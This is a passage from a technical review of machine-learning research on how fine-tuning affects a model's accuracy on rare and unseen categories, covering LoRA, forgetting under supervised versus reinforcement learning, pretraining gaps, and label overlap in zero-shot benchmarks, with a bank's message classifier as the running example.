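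The set-up already favoured the rare categories in two ways. The classification head started from CLIP's representations of the category names. The loss also added the logarithm of each category's frequency to its logit during training, so the model didn't have to learn the frequencies.

| Weights trained | ImageNet-LT: frequent / rare | Places-LT: frequent / rare |
|---|---|---|
| None (untuned CLIP) | 69.0% / 67.2% | 37.5% / 45.9% |
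| Classification head only | 77.9% / 67.7% | 49.3% / 47.8% |
| All | 81.3% / 51.9% | 51.9% / 35.0% |
| LoRA | 80.4% / 73.9% | 51.4% / 50.9% |
| A small, arbitrary selection | 80.9% / 72.5% | 51.7% / 50.8% |

*Accuracy in LIFT+. "Frequent" means more than 100 training pictures and "rare" means fewer than 20, but never zero.*

Fine-tuning all the weights lowered the model's accuracy on rare categories by 15 points on ImageNet-LT and 11 on Places-LT, even though the training data included examples of them. LoRA raised accuracy on the same categories by 7 and 5 points, and on frequent categories it came within a point of full fine-tuning. Training an arbitrary selection of weights did almost as well as LoRA, so how many weights change seems to matter more than which ones.

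Shi and colleagues explain the loss with a short proposition. Let φ be a picture's features, *P<sub>s</sub>* the distribution of the training data and *P<sub>t</sub>* that of the test data. Since all categories are equally common in the test data, Bayes' rule gives

$$P_s(j \mid \phi) \;\propto\; P_t(j \mid \phi)\; P_s(j)\; \zeta_j, \qquad \zeta_j = \frac{P_s(\phi \mid j)}{P_t(\phi \mid j)}$$

The adjusted loss corrects for the frequency *P<sub>s</sub>(j)* but assumes that ζ equals 1, meaning that a category's training pictures have the same distribution of features as new pictures of it. If a new picture's features are five times less common in its category's training pictures than in that category's test pictures, ζ is 1/5. The odds of the right answer then fall by a factor of five, provided ζ stays at 1 for every other category. The team found this kind of mismatch in rare categories after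 full fine-tuning, but with lightweight methods the training and test distributions nearly overlapped.

The proposition shows the effect a mismatch would have, but not that full fine-tuning must cause one. Peng, Zhang and Cheung (2025), in *Semantic-guided Fine-tuning of Foundation Model for Long-tailed Visual Recognition*, attribute the mismatch partly to the data, because a handful of pictures shows only part of what a category can look like. On this view, the model overfits a few examples, which is different from forgetting. This can't happen to a category with no examples, for which *P<sub>s</sub>*(φ | *j*) isn't defined.

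LoRA and similar methods don't protect rare categories by themselves. When Shi and colleagues trained one of their lightweight versions with the ordinary loss, accuracy on rare ImageNet-LT categories was 43.3%, compared with 73.4% with the adjusted loss. The 43.3% was also lower than the accuracy of full fine-tuning with the adjusted loss. So a bank that switched to LoRA but kept the ordinary loss might gain little on its rare topics.

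### The random head and what came after it

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) proposed an older explanation of why fine-tuning does harm, called feature distortion, for image models. The paper compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains a new classification head without changing the rest of the network. Across ten tests, fine-tuning was more accurate on pictures like the training data (85% against 83%) but less accurate on pictures that differed from it, for example in style (59% against 66%).

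In their explanation, the new head starts with random weights, so its first predictions are badly wrong. The gradients from these large errors then change features that were already good, but only in directions that occur in the training inputs.

For example, suppose that each input consists of two numbers, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, and that the right answer is 2*x*<sub>1</sub> + 2*x*<sub>2</sub>. Pretraining has produced the ideal feature, *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>, so the head only needs to multiply it by 2. In the fine-tuning data, *x*<sub>2</sub> is always zero. Linear probing still gives the multiplier 2, which is right for every input. Fine-tuning from a head of zero in very small steps changes both the feature and the head, giving the feature 1.6*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> and the multiplier 1.25. The model then computes 2*x*<sub>1</sub> + 1.25*x*<sub>2</sub>,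 which is right for all the fine-tuning data but wrong whenever *x*<sub>2</sub> isn't zero.

Kumar and colleagues recommended training the head first and then the whole network. This takes little extra computation and raised accuracy on the unfamiliar pictures by 10 points over ordinary fine-tuning. It seems to help much less with rare categories, since a head can't learn much about a category from a few pictures, or anything about a category with no pictures. In *LIFT+*, accuracy on rare ImageNet-LT categories was 64.4% with a random head, 66.3% with a head trained first, and 73.4% with a head built from the category names.

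The theory of feature distortion is now mainly of historical interest, because accuracy still fell in later experiments without a random head. In *Lipsum-FT*, Nam, Heo and Lee (2024) fine-tuned CLIP on photographs, using a head built from the category names. Average accuracy on paintings, clip art, infographics and sketches fell from 58.3% to 54.7%. Fine-tuning also changed the features of these pictures more than those of the photographs, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

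Nam and colleagues predicted the loss on unfamiliar styles better by measuring how much fine-tuning had changed the match between pictures and thousands of random strings of text. Models with larger changes did worse. This is a reason to worry about unseen categories too, because CLIP can recognise an unseen category only by matching a picture to the category's name.

Fine-tuning in the same format as pretraining avoids the new head. Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Finetune like you pretrain*, turned each label into a caption and kept training CLIP to match pictures with captions. Accuracy on unfamiliar data was on average 4.2 points higher than with ordinary full fine-tuning, and accuracy on familiar data also rose. A version with the same captions but the usual classification loss did worse, so the caption format alone doesn't explain the gain, and the team has no complete explanation.

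In language models, the equivalent is to let the model complete a sentence such as "This movie is ...". Raman, Maini and colleagues did this with small models such as RoBERTa in *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (2023). The method raised accuracy by 2% on five sentiment tasks from unfamiliar sources and by an average of 8% on texts altered to fool the model, but it took about twice the computation. Adding random weights to the sentence-completion model sharply reduced its robustness, so a random head seems to do some harm in text models too.

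The sentence-completion model was about as robust with arbitrary answer words, such as "jack" and "jill", as with meaningful ones. A label's meaning apparently matters little when the category has plenty of examples. Raman and colleagues didn't test unseen categories, where the model has only the label's meaning to go on. Most language models now write their answers as text, so they have no randomly initialized head to set off feature distortion.

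### Evidence that unseen categories survive

CoOp, the prompt-tuning method from the first section, made CLIP worse on unseen categories. The vectors it learns go into the prompt for every category, so fitting them to the seen ones also changes how the model represents the others. Newer methods mostly avoid this. Tian, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Neutral-Reference Prompting for Vision-Language Models*, compare several of them on the same 11 datasets, again with 16 training pictures per category:

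| Method | Seen categories | Unseen categories |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned CLIP | 69.3% | 74.2% |
| CoOp (2022) | 82.7% | 63.2% |
| CoCoOp (2022) | 80.5% | 71.7% |
| PromptSRC (2023) | 84.3% | 76.1% |
| MMRL (2025) | 85.7% | 77.2% |
| MMRL with Tian and colleagues' correction (2026) | 85.7% | 78.0% |

*The figures for untuned CLIP come from the earlier study by Zhou and colleagues.*

The trade-off between seen and unseen categories has therefore largely disappeared on this test. MMRL beats untuned CLIP by 16 points on seen categories, though by only 3 on unseen ones. It adds trainable parts only to the upper layers and penalises changes to one of CLIP's original outputs. When tested on unseen categories, the model chooses only among those categories, so the test can't reveal a bias toward seen ones.

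Tian and colleagues argue that tuning mainly changes the directions associated with seen categories and largely preserves the relations among unseen ones. On this view, many of the remaining errors come from biases learned in pretraining. For example, a model may often mistake category A for category B but rarely B for A. Tuning corrects such a bias if the training data include examples of both categories; otherwise the bias remains.

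To detect these biases, the team gave the model inputs with no specific content, namely the average of all the training pictures and a caption such as "a photo of an object". If the model preferred B to A on these inputs, and the evidence for B in an actual picture was weak, they switched the answer to A. In the most lopsided confusions, the direction of the error matched this preference 79.7% of the time.

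That is good evidence that pretraining biases survive tuning, but weaker evidence that everything else does. The mathematical argument assumes that tuning affects unseen categories only a little. The correction improved accuracy by only about a point, and for MMRL, more than half of the average gain came from a single dataset of satellite pictures. The correction doesn't require retraining the final model, but choosing its thresholds requires several short training runs on subsets of the seen categories.

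### Why both findings can be right

The experiments on LIFT and on prompt tuning differ in several important ways. The LIFT experiments tested categories with a few training examples and allowed any category as an answer, while the prompt-tuning studies tested categories with no training examples and allowed only unseen categories as answers. Full fine-tuning also changes all of an image network's weights (about 86 million), whereas the prompt-tuning methods train only small additions.

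The amount of weight change can't be the whole explanation, because Mai and colleagues also trained all the weights and found that features usually improved for categories left out of training. Overfitting explains both results better. A model can memorise five training pictures of a rare category and then fail to recognise a sixth, but it has no pictures of an absent category to memorise. If this is right, a few examples can do more harm than none when all the weights are trained, as the phone-behaviour results also suggested.

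A direct test would remove the pictures of rare categories from ImageNet-LT, fine-tune all the weights on the remaining pictures, and measure both kinds of accuracy. If unseen-only accuracy stayed at or above the untuned model's, the rare examples would probably have caused the loss of accuracy.

### Forgetting in language models

For language models, most of the evidence concerns whole abilities rather than categories. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools. They compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones, here the correct ones, more probable. They trained dozens of versions with different settings, then tested them on six benchmarks of unrelated abilities, such as general knowledge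 and programming.

Reinforcement learning improved the models' performance on the new task and hardly changed their other scores. Supervised fine-tuning produced similar improvements but substantially lowered scores on other tasks, especially after training on mathematics.

The best predictor of the loss was how far the model's answers had moved from those of the original model. The team measured this on inputs *x* from the new task, with π<sub>0</sub> as the original model and π as the tuned one:

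$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\Big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much training changes a model's output probabilities. Suppose a model splits its probability equally between two correct wordings. If training leaves them at 50% each, the divergence is zero. If training raises one to 98% and lowers the other to 2%, the divergence is 1.27 nats, although the model is no more accurate than before.

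Shenfeld and colleagues tested this idea in a small network that they had pretrained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any even digit as a correct answer when the image showed an even digit, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A simple curve based on the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in this network and 71% in the language models.

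The team also used the digits for a test that is hard to run on a language model. They calculated which fully correct labelling was closest to the network's existing predictions. Supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting because the model trains on its own answers. Learning from mistakes doesn't appear to be essential, because a version that learned only from its correct answers also stayed close to the original model.

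Later studies support the main finding more clearly than the explanation. *GFT* (2026) reports that supervised training lowered accuracy on arithmetic word problems and on science and mathematics exams, while reinforcement learning largely preserved it and stayed closer to the original model. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), reinforcement learning also preserved more, even though it had a larger KL divergence than supervised training. The two methods did about equally well there after light training, and the gap appeared only when the model had adapted strongly to the new task. A large KL divergence is therefore probably a useful warning sign of forgetting, but it doesn't always predict which method forgets more.

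How much a model forgets also depends on the source of the training answers. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used answers written by a large Qwen model to train a smaller Qwen model and a Gemma model from another company. The Gemma model forgot much more. The smaller Qwen model, trained on these answers with supervised learning, even beat the models trained with reinforcement learning on one set of difficult science questions. These results fit the digit experiment, since answers from a related model are presumably closer to what the smaller model would have written.

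### Would reinforcement learning help a classifier?

A model can write many different correct solutions to a mathematics problem, but the bank's model may have only one correct answer per message, such as "lost card". If so, reinforcement learning has much less room to differ from supervised training.

As in the last section, a supervised step moves the logit of each label *a* in proportion to 1[*a* = *c*] − *p<sub>a</sub>*, where *c* is the correct label and *p<sub>a</sub>* is the probability of *a*. If the reward is 1 for the correct label and 0 for all others, the exact reinforcement-learning step is

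$$p_c\,\big(\mathbf{1}[a = c] - p_a\big)$$

"Bereavement" is never correct in the training data, so both methods lower its logit on every example. When the model gives the right label a probability of 0.5, reinforcement learning lowers that logit half as much. The bias toward seen categories should therefore grow more slowly per step with reinforcement learning, but it doesn't go away.

Supervised training and reinforcement learning do differ when several wordings are correct. In *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a simple linear model with two possible meanings and several equally good ways to express each. They proved that supervised training on a new task can introduce errors on an old task that the model had performed perfectly, even if every training answer is correct. Reinforcement learning introduced no errors under the same conditions.

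The errors come from the way the model chooses its answer. Suppose the bank's examples always label lost cards "lost card", but label disputes "disputed charge", "charge dispute" or "wrong charge". The model outputs the single wording with the highest score, and "lost card" can score higher for reasons unrelated to the message. The model then answers "lost card" for some disputes.

The proof assumes that one meaning has a more dominant wording than the other, and it covers only a limited amount of training. Liang and colleagues confirmed the effect in simulations of the same simple model, not in a trained language model. Still, spelling each label the same way every time takes no extra work and would remove the imbalance the proof depends on.

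Reinforcement learning takes much more computation than that. The model generates answers throughout training, usually several for each input, and something has to score them. The bank can score answers easily because it has labelled messages, but the extra computation is probably worth it only if the model writes out its reasoning before it gives a label.

### Cheaper ways to stay close to the original model

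LoRA is the easiest precaution, because many people already use it to save memory. *LIFT+* reports LoRA's advantage on rare categories for an image-text model. In language models, LoRA's smaller effect on token probabilities, noted in the first section, should also reduce forgetting if Shenfeld and colleagues are right about the cause. However, LoRA has less capacity to learn from large datasets.

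Another option is to average the old and new weights after training:

$$\theta = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{tuned}} + (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}}$$

Goyal and colleagues describe averaging the two models' weights as a way to improve accuracy on unfamiliar data without extra training. It also avoids the main drawback of averaging their *predictions*, as Tu and colleagues did, which requires running both models on every input. LoRA makes averaging the weights even simpler because the tuned matrix is *W* + γ*BA*. Averaging it with *W* gives *W* + αγ*BA*, so the bank would only have to multiply the added part by α.

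The benefit of averaging varies a lot. Nam and colleagues tested a related method that keeps a running average of the weights during training. For the model trained on photographs, it raised average accuracy on the four unfamiliar styles from 54.7% to 58.0%, almost the level of untuned CLIP, without lowering accuracy on photographs. It recovered much less for a model trained on ImageNet, whose accuracy on artistic renditions was 76.3% before fine-tuning, 68.5% after ordinary fine-tuning and 70.2% with the running average.

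These tests changed the style of the pictures but not the categories. Choosing α is also harder for unseen categories. If the bank picks the value that works best on its labelled messages, it ignores accuracy on the topics missing from them. It could instead use pseudo cross-validation, as for the calibration constant, but this requires extra training runs.

The remaining option is to mix other data into the fine-tuning set. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a model that is a weighted mix of an old behaviour and a new one. Supervised training on new data alone drives the weight of the old behaviour to zero. If a fraction λ of the data shows the old behaviour, its weight settles at λ. The result probably overstates the risk of forgetting in real language models, which can respond differently to different prompts and don't have to divide a fixed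 total weight between old and new behaviour.

Mixing in data makes training longer, and too much of it can interfere with learning the task, as general conversations may have done in the phone-behaviour study. A more basic limitation for the bank is that general text never includes "bereavement" as the right answer to one of the bank's prompts. Such text may preserve what the model knows about death and inheritance, but it does little to stop training from lowering that label's score.

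## How much depends on what the model learned in pretraining?

Keeping a model close to its original weights can help only with categories it learned in pretraining. One common view is that fine-tuning on some categories teaches the model the task, including what form the answer takes and which parts of the input matter, while whatever it gets right about other categories comes from pretraining. If so, among the categories left out of fine-tuning, the model should do best on those it learned well in pretraining and fail on those that pretraining didn't cover.

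### The cost of a bad start

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Prior Barriers*, express part of this view mathematically. They treat fine-tuning as a choice among "concepts". A concept θ is a complete rule for answering, which assigns a probability to every possible answer to every input. Pretraining gives each concept some support π(θ). Let θ* be the correct concept and *A* the set of concepts that differ from it by at least some chosen distance. The *prior barrier* compares the correct concept with its best-supported rival:

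$$B = \sup_{\theta \in A} \log\frac{\pi(\theta)}{\pi(\theta^*)}$$

A barrier of 5 means pretraining gave the strongest rival *e*<sup>5</sup>, or about 148, times as much support as the correct concept. If the barrier is zero or negative, no rival starts with more support than the correct concept.

Training examples help to rule out a rival only if it predicts different answers from the correct concept. The *distinguishing evidence* is the average KL divergence between the two sets of predictions on the training inputs, for the rival that is hardest to tell apart:

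$$\epsilon = \inf_{\theta \in A} \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\theta^*}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

Now let *m* be the prior mass very close to the correct concept (measured relative to the support for that concept itself), and δ the share of support that may remain on rivals after training. Wang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this many examples are enough:

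$$n \ge \frac{8}{\epsilon}\left(\max(B, 0) + \log\frac{1}{m\,\delta}\right)$$

With invented values of 0.1 for the evidence, 0.5 for the prior mass and 0.05 for the remaining error, the formula gives about 295 examples without a barrier and about 695 with a barrier of 5. Each unit of barrier adds another 80 examples.

The theorem also sets a minimum sample size, which can be much larger than either number. It equals (8*M*²/ε²) log(*N*/η), where *M* limits how strongly a single example can favour one concept over another, *N* counts the small regions needed to cover all the rivals, and η is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. Even with *M* = 1, *N* = 1 and η = 0.05, the minimum is about 2,400 examples. This minimum doesn't depend on the barrier, which would have to exceed 26 in this example to raise the total. The formula is therefore less useful for deciding how many examples to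 collect than for showing what makes a concept hard to learn.

Wang and colleagues don't analyse categories without examples, so applying their theorem to unseen categories is an inference. Two rules for the bank's messages could both label the three seen topics correctly, but one could label messages about a death "bereavement" and the other "login trouble". If the training data contain no such messages, the two rules predict the same answers on every training example. The evidence is then zero and the theorem no longer applies, since the number of examples in its formula grows without limit as the evidence approaches zero. In the underlying Bayesian model, the relative support for the two rules stays where pretraining left it. If pretraining favoured "bereavement" by 20 to 1, the ratio is still 20 to 1 after a million messages about lost cards. If pretraining favoured "login trouble", those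 messages can't correct it.

Seen categories can still provide evidence about unseen ones if each rival rule applies to both. For example, "follow the definitions in the prompt" and "ignore the definitions" give different answers on seen categories, so training can favour the first rule, which also helps with new definitions. That would explain why GoLLIE improved on labels it had never trained on. Real fine-tuning can also do worse than the Bayesian model, because it lowers the logits of unseen labels even when the data contain no evidence against them.

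The experiments barely test the bound. Wang and colleagues used the theory to design a method for choosing 5,000 or 10,000 training examples from a pool of about 300,000. They estimated each barrier from how closely the untuned model's answers resembled right and wrong ones, because nobody can observe π directly. In four comparisons across two 7-billion-parameter models, the method beat the best alternative by 0.2–0.9 points three times and tied with random selection once. Choosing examples according to the barriers beat an equal split among five abilities by only 0.3–0.6 points, whereas changing one unrelated setting of the method raised the score by 0.75 points. A direct test would measure the barrier for many concepts, vary the number of examples of each, and check whether the number needed rises with the barrier.

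### Knowledge that shows only after fine-tuning

*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a model must already have the knowledge before fine-tuning. It uses the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes do, which gives each term a numerical identifier. The researchers fine-tuned a language model on some terms and their identifiers, then tested it on 379 other terms that it had got wrong before training. The model learned to give the right identifier for 5.8% of them, or about 22. This count is lenient because it includes any term that the model got right at some point during training.

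Before fine-tuning, the researchers also sampled the model's answers with more randomness than usual. If the right identifier appeared in any sample, the model was much more likely to get that term right after fine-tuning. It also did better on terms whose identifiers were common in biomedical papers. Fine-tuning seems to have made a few facts that the model had partly learned in pretraining easier to retrieve. Identifiers are about the least favourable case for transfer because they are largely arbitrary, so learning some of them is almost no help with the rest.

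Transfer looks very different when the model can work out the answer from context. In *Learning the Cue or Learning the Word?*, Kurtyigit, Schulte im Walde and Fraser (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa to decide whether a verb is used literally or metaphorically, as in "the committee absorbed the cost". They removed every training example for 30 verbs and compared the model's results on those verbs with its results on 30 verbs that stayed in the training data.

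| Information available to the model | F1, verbs in training | F1, verbs left out |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence and verb | 0.817 | 0.672 |
| Sentence with the verb hidden | 0.746 | 0.681 |
| Verb alone | 0.689 | 0.551 |

*Random guessing gives about 0.5.*

Hiding the verb made no real difference to the model's performance on verbs left out of training. Most of the transfer therefore apparently came from the surrounding words, and little from what the model had learned about the verb in pretraining. The model did worse on these verbs than on trained ones mainly because it missed more metaphors, finding 57% of them compared with 78% for trained verbs.

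The researchers also found no correlation between a left-out verb's frequency in general text and the model's F1 score on it. This is a weak test of whether pretraining matters, because the 30 verbs include "go", "make", "feel" and "send", and RoBERTa surely learned all 30 well in pretraining. Only the verbs were left out of fine-tuning, which included thousands of examples of each answer, "literal" and "metaphorical". The result is most relevant to the bank if customers describe a familiar problem in unfamiliar words.

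### Concepts that pretraining left out

*Reproducible Vision-Language Models Meet Concepts Out of Pre-Training* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents LAION-Beyond, a benchmark for testing models on concepts missing from pretraining. The benchmark uses OpenCLIP, an open version of the image-text model CLIP, because OpenCLIP's training data, a collection called LAION, are public. The team found 674 concepts whose names never occur in the 400 million captions of one LAION dataset, and 324 comparable concepts whose names do. Together, the concepts cover nine domains, including animals, food, landmarks and Pokémon.

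The team first grouped the pictures by their features alone and measured how well the groups matched the true categories. It then used OpenCLIP to name the pictures without any examples. Finally, it froze both parts of the model and trained only the vectors that represent each missing concept's name, using four pictures per concept.

| | Name in pretraining captions | Name absent |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering accuracy | 68.2% | 63.1% |
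| Zero-shot naming | 53.4% | 18.7% |
| Naming after name training | 53.4% (no examples) | 77.7% |

*Averages over the nine domains. The model chooses only among concepts of the same group and domain.*

OpenCLIP could therefore separate pictures of the missing concepts almost as well as the others, but it usually couldn't match them to their names. Four labelled pictures fixed most of this without changing how the model processed images. When the candidates included both groups of concepts, name training raised accuracy over all the pictures from 24.7% to 60.7%.

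A theory by Mehta and Harchaoui (2025), in *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction*, helps to explain why naming fails. In their account, a model such as CLIP reaches a label *y* from a picture *x* by way of possible captions *z*:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_z Q(z \mid x)\,\rho(y \mid z)$$

Pretraining supplies *Q*, which links pictures to captions, and the prompts supply ρ, which links captions to labels. The error has three sources: prompts that don't fit the data, information in the picture that a caption wouldn't convey, and the limited amount of pretraining data and prompts. If a Pokémon's name never occurs in the pretraining captions, *Q* assigns zero probability to every caption that would lead to its label, so the label has zero probability too. Real models do somewhat better because they build unfamiliar names from familiar pieces of words.

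"Absent" here means that a concept's name is missing, though pictures of it may still be present. OpenCLIP may have trained on pictures of a rare beetle captioned "beetle", which would help explain why such pictures form clusters. The naming gap is partly due to the missing group having more candidates, and it narrowed when Chen and colleagues corrected for this. On a smaller set of concepts missing from the much larger LAION-5B collection, models named the missing concepts *better* than the included ones, with or without the correction. The two groups probably differ in difficulty in ways that the team didn't control for.

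Some of this should also apply to language models. A bank's model may group forty messages about the same new product without linking them to the product's invented name. But a text model has an advantage over OpenCLIP, because customers may write the name and the bank can define it in the prompt. The failure would probably be worst for an internal code name that no customer uses.

The arithmetic experiment by Zeng and colleagues shows how few examples can make up for a gap in pretraining. Their filtered web text still contained number words but almost no arithmetic. Without examples of sums that included zero, the model pretrained on this text failed at them. Its accuracy passed 60% with 64 examples and 90% with 1,024. To reach a given accuracy, it needed on average 48.5% fewer of these examples than the same network without pretraining. Pretraining can therefore reduce the number of examples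 a model needs to learn a skill, even when it doesn't teach the skill itself.

Zeng and colleagues withheld digits one at a time and found that zero and nine were the hardest. In base 8, zero and seven were the hardest, which suggests that the highest digit is difficult because it is most involved in carrying. Another possible explanation is that the model fills in a missing digit from similar ones. They found that the vectors for zero and nine resembled those of fewer other digits than the vectors for four and five did. This fits the analysis of image classifiers, in which an unseen example moves mostly with the seen examples most like it.

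Models can learn some skills without being explicitly trained on them. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, withheld the training signal for individual skills from models of chess, web text and several other kinds of sequence. In chess, they gave one model no training signal for replies to check, yet it was nearly as good at ranking the legal replies as a model with that training. This is probably because a model can learn a lot about getting out of check from the rest of chess, whereas a small network, at least, can learn much less about zero from sums that don't include it.

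Marosi and Antal then trained the models on the withheld data, and the models learned the skill from a small fraction of the data that an untrained model would need. The models learned an unrelated control rule of equal difficulty much more slowly, so the advantage wasn't just that trained models learn everything faster. A 7-billion-parameter model regained a withheld programming language in the same way.

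*Introducing talkie* (2026) describes models with a still larger gap in pretraining, because they were trained only on text from before 1931. Given a few example Python programs in the prompt, these models can write some correct new ones, although nothing in their training text describes a digital computer. They do far worse than models trained on web text, which includes code. This isn't zero-shot, and a short program may need only small changes to one of the examples.

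### Connecting two models that already know the concept

Jung, Yu and Shim (2025), in *Prompt the Unseen*, report a success rate that seems to contradict the LAION-Beyond result. They connected a pretrained image encoder to a pretrained language model through a projection layer, a single matrix that converts image features into vectors the language model can use. They froze both models and trained only this matrix. The training data consisted of boxes drawn around objects in photographs, each with one of 1,780 labels. They then tested the system on 1,246 other labels.

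With four labels to choose from, the system was right 84.2% of the time on seen labels and 74.2% on unseen ones. Jung and colleagues describe this as retaining 88% of the performance. Guessing would give 25%, though, and the system retained 83% of its accuracy above that level. The four options were also either all seen or all unseen labels, so the test, like unseen-only accuracy, can't detect a bias toward seen labels.

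The high retention doesn't show that the system learned new concepts. The unseen labels include "beach", "boat" and "clock", which were certainly in the pretraining data of both the language model and the image encoder (taken from CLIP). The projection layer only had to learn to translate between the two models' representations. If the two models arrange concepts in roughly similar ways, a translation that works for 1,780 labels should also work for many others. In LAION-Beyond, the names had no useful link to the pictures, so this kind of translation wasn't possible.

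DINOv2, an image encoder trained on pictures alone, reached 72.7% on unseen labels, so the similarity between the two models doesn't come only from CLIP's training on text. The unseen objects may have appeared in the background of training photographs, since the team withheld the objects' labels but not every picture that contained them.

*Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) uses a stricter filter, removing every image-text pair from the fine-tuning data that named or probably showed a held-out object, such as a zebra or a pizza. The language model could still recognise these objects when asked about them in words. As the title indicates, the paper traces failures of vision-language models to a lasting mismatch between representations, so a model may not be able to apply what its language model knows about an object to a picture of it.

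In *Prompt the Unseen*, keeping every label with fewer pictures of each gave better accuracy on unseen labels than keeping fewer labels with all their pictures, when the total number of examples was the same. Halving the data by removing pictures from every label barely reduced that accuracy. If this holds for text, the bank should label a few messages on many topics before it labels thousands on three.

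### How often, and how large?

Most concepts appear in pretraining but are not common in it. For image-text models, Udandarao and colleagues found that zero-shot performance rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of a concept's frequency in pretraining. If going from 100 to 1,000 pictures of a concept adds five points, going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds about five more. The pattern held in all 16 of their main comparisons and in tests that controlled for similarity between the training and test data.

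How often individual objects appear in pretraining also matters when a model is tested on new combinations of them. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP models on photographs containing sets of objects that had each appeared in the pretraining data, but never together. When searching for a photograph from its caption, the models did about as well on these as on familiar combinations. The geometric mean of the objects' frequencies predicted how well the models did. By this measure, one object with a million pictures and another with 100 count the same as two with 10,000 each, so a single rare object lowers the predicted performance for the whole combination. The main test counted a search as successful if the right photograph was among the first ten results, which a model might sometimes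 achieve by recognising only one of the objects.

The evidence on frequency is more mixed for language models. *LongTail-Swap* (2025), a benchmark for rare words, shows that accuracy drops sharply from frequent words to rare ones, but small models still scored above chance on words that had occurred only once in training. They may have learned from that single occurrence or inferred the meaning from parts of the word. Word counts are also a poor measure of how much a model has learned about an idea. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) reports that models acquired "active voice" later than its very common words would suggest, and the idea of splitting long proofs into lemmas much earlier. The bank therefore can't judge how much a model has learned about "power of attorney" by counting the phrase on the web. Testing the untuned model on a few dozen messages about it would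 be more reliable.

Larger language models usually transfer better, though few studies isolate the effect of size. Jung and colleagues tried three sizes in their image-text system:

| Language model | Seen labels | Unseen labels | Share of above-chance accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights | 74.9% | 59.4% | 69% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion weights | 79.4% | 67.6% | 78% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | 84.2% | 74.2% | 83% |

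*The last column is calculated from the other two.*

The two Qwen models give the fairest comparison of size, since Llama also differs in design and training data. The larger one gained 4.5 points on seen labels and 8.2 on unseen ones. Size made less of a difference in the phone-behaviour study, where relative gains were similar on frequent and rare behaviours.

All of these models are tiny by the standards of late 2026, and newer models have improved in other ways too. Marosi and Antal found that as their models improved at everything else, they needed a smaller share of the original data to regain a withheld skill. If that continues at larger scales, a leading model might need only a handful of examples to learn a category that its pretraining missed.

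## Were the "unseen" categories really unseen?

Researchers rarely know everything in a model's pretraining data. They choose the fine-tuning data, but keeping a category out of it is still hard because the same category can appear under another name. This problem is called label overlap, and it occurs when the training data contain categories identical or close in meaning to those that the test treats as unseen. Suppose the bank tests its model on "bereavement" as an unseen topic, while the fine-tuning data include a topic called "deceased account holder". A search of the labels for "bereavement" finds nothing, even though the model has trained on messages about it.

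Most of the evidence comes from named entity recognition, GoLLIE's main task, where each category is a type of entity such as "person" or "disease". Teams often call a test zero-shot if they left the test *dataset* out of training, but the other training datasets can still include the same entity types. In *InstructUIE*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model with 11 billion weights on 18 datasets, tested it on seven others, and wrote that the training and test tasks "do not overlap at all". In *Show Less, Instruct More*, Zamai, Zugarini and colleagues (2024) reported that InstructUIE had already been trained on 20% of the test types. For three models that used a much larger training set, they found that 52 of the 55 test types, or 95%, had appeared in training.

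### Five training sets, seven benchmarks

Golde, Haller and colleagues (2024), in *FAMILIARITY*, examined how much this overlap inflates scores. They trained copies of the small GLiNER model on five large training sets, two labelled automatically from knowledge bases and three labelled by large language models. They trained each model three times with different random seeds, and for the same number of steps so that the larger sets had no advantage. The AskNews model was an exception because it started from the NuNER model and so had trained on both sets. The seven benchmarks cover questions about films and restaurants, and texts on artificial intelligence, literature, music, politics and science.

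Four of the five training sets contained more than 80% of the test types, and in some cases all of them. Types seen in training generally got higher F1 scores than types that weren't. Among the types seen in training, F1 was 0.04 to 0.08 higher for each tenfold increase in training mentions.

This comparison alone can't show that overlap caused the higher scores, because the types that appear in every training set, such as "person" and "country", are probably also the easiest to recognise. A better experiment would keep the test types the same and change the training types, which requires a measure of how closely a training set matches a test set.

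### How Familiarity works

An exact match of names would miss "human" when the test type is "person". Golde and colleagues' metric, Familiarity, therefore compares meanings, and it also takes account of how often each training type occurs. For one test type, the calculation goes as follows:

1. A sentence-embedding model turns the name of every type into a vector.
2. The cosine similarity between the test type and each training type gives a number up to 1. Negative values become 0.
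3. Each similarity enters a list once for every mention of that training type in the data.
4. The list is sorted from highest to lowest, and only the top *K* entries stay. The team used *K* = 1,000.
5. A weighted average gives the first entry a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on.

With *s<sub>k</sub>* as the *k*th similarity in the sorted list, the formula is

$$\text{Familiarity} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k / k}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} 1/k}$$

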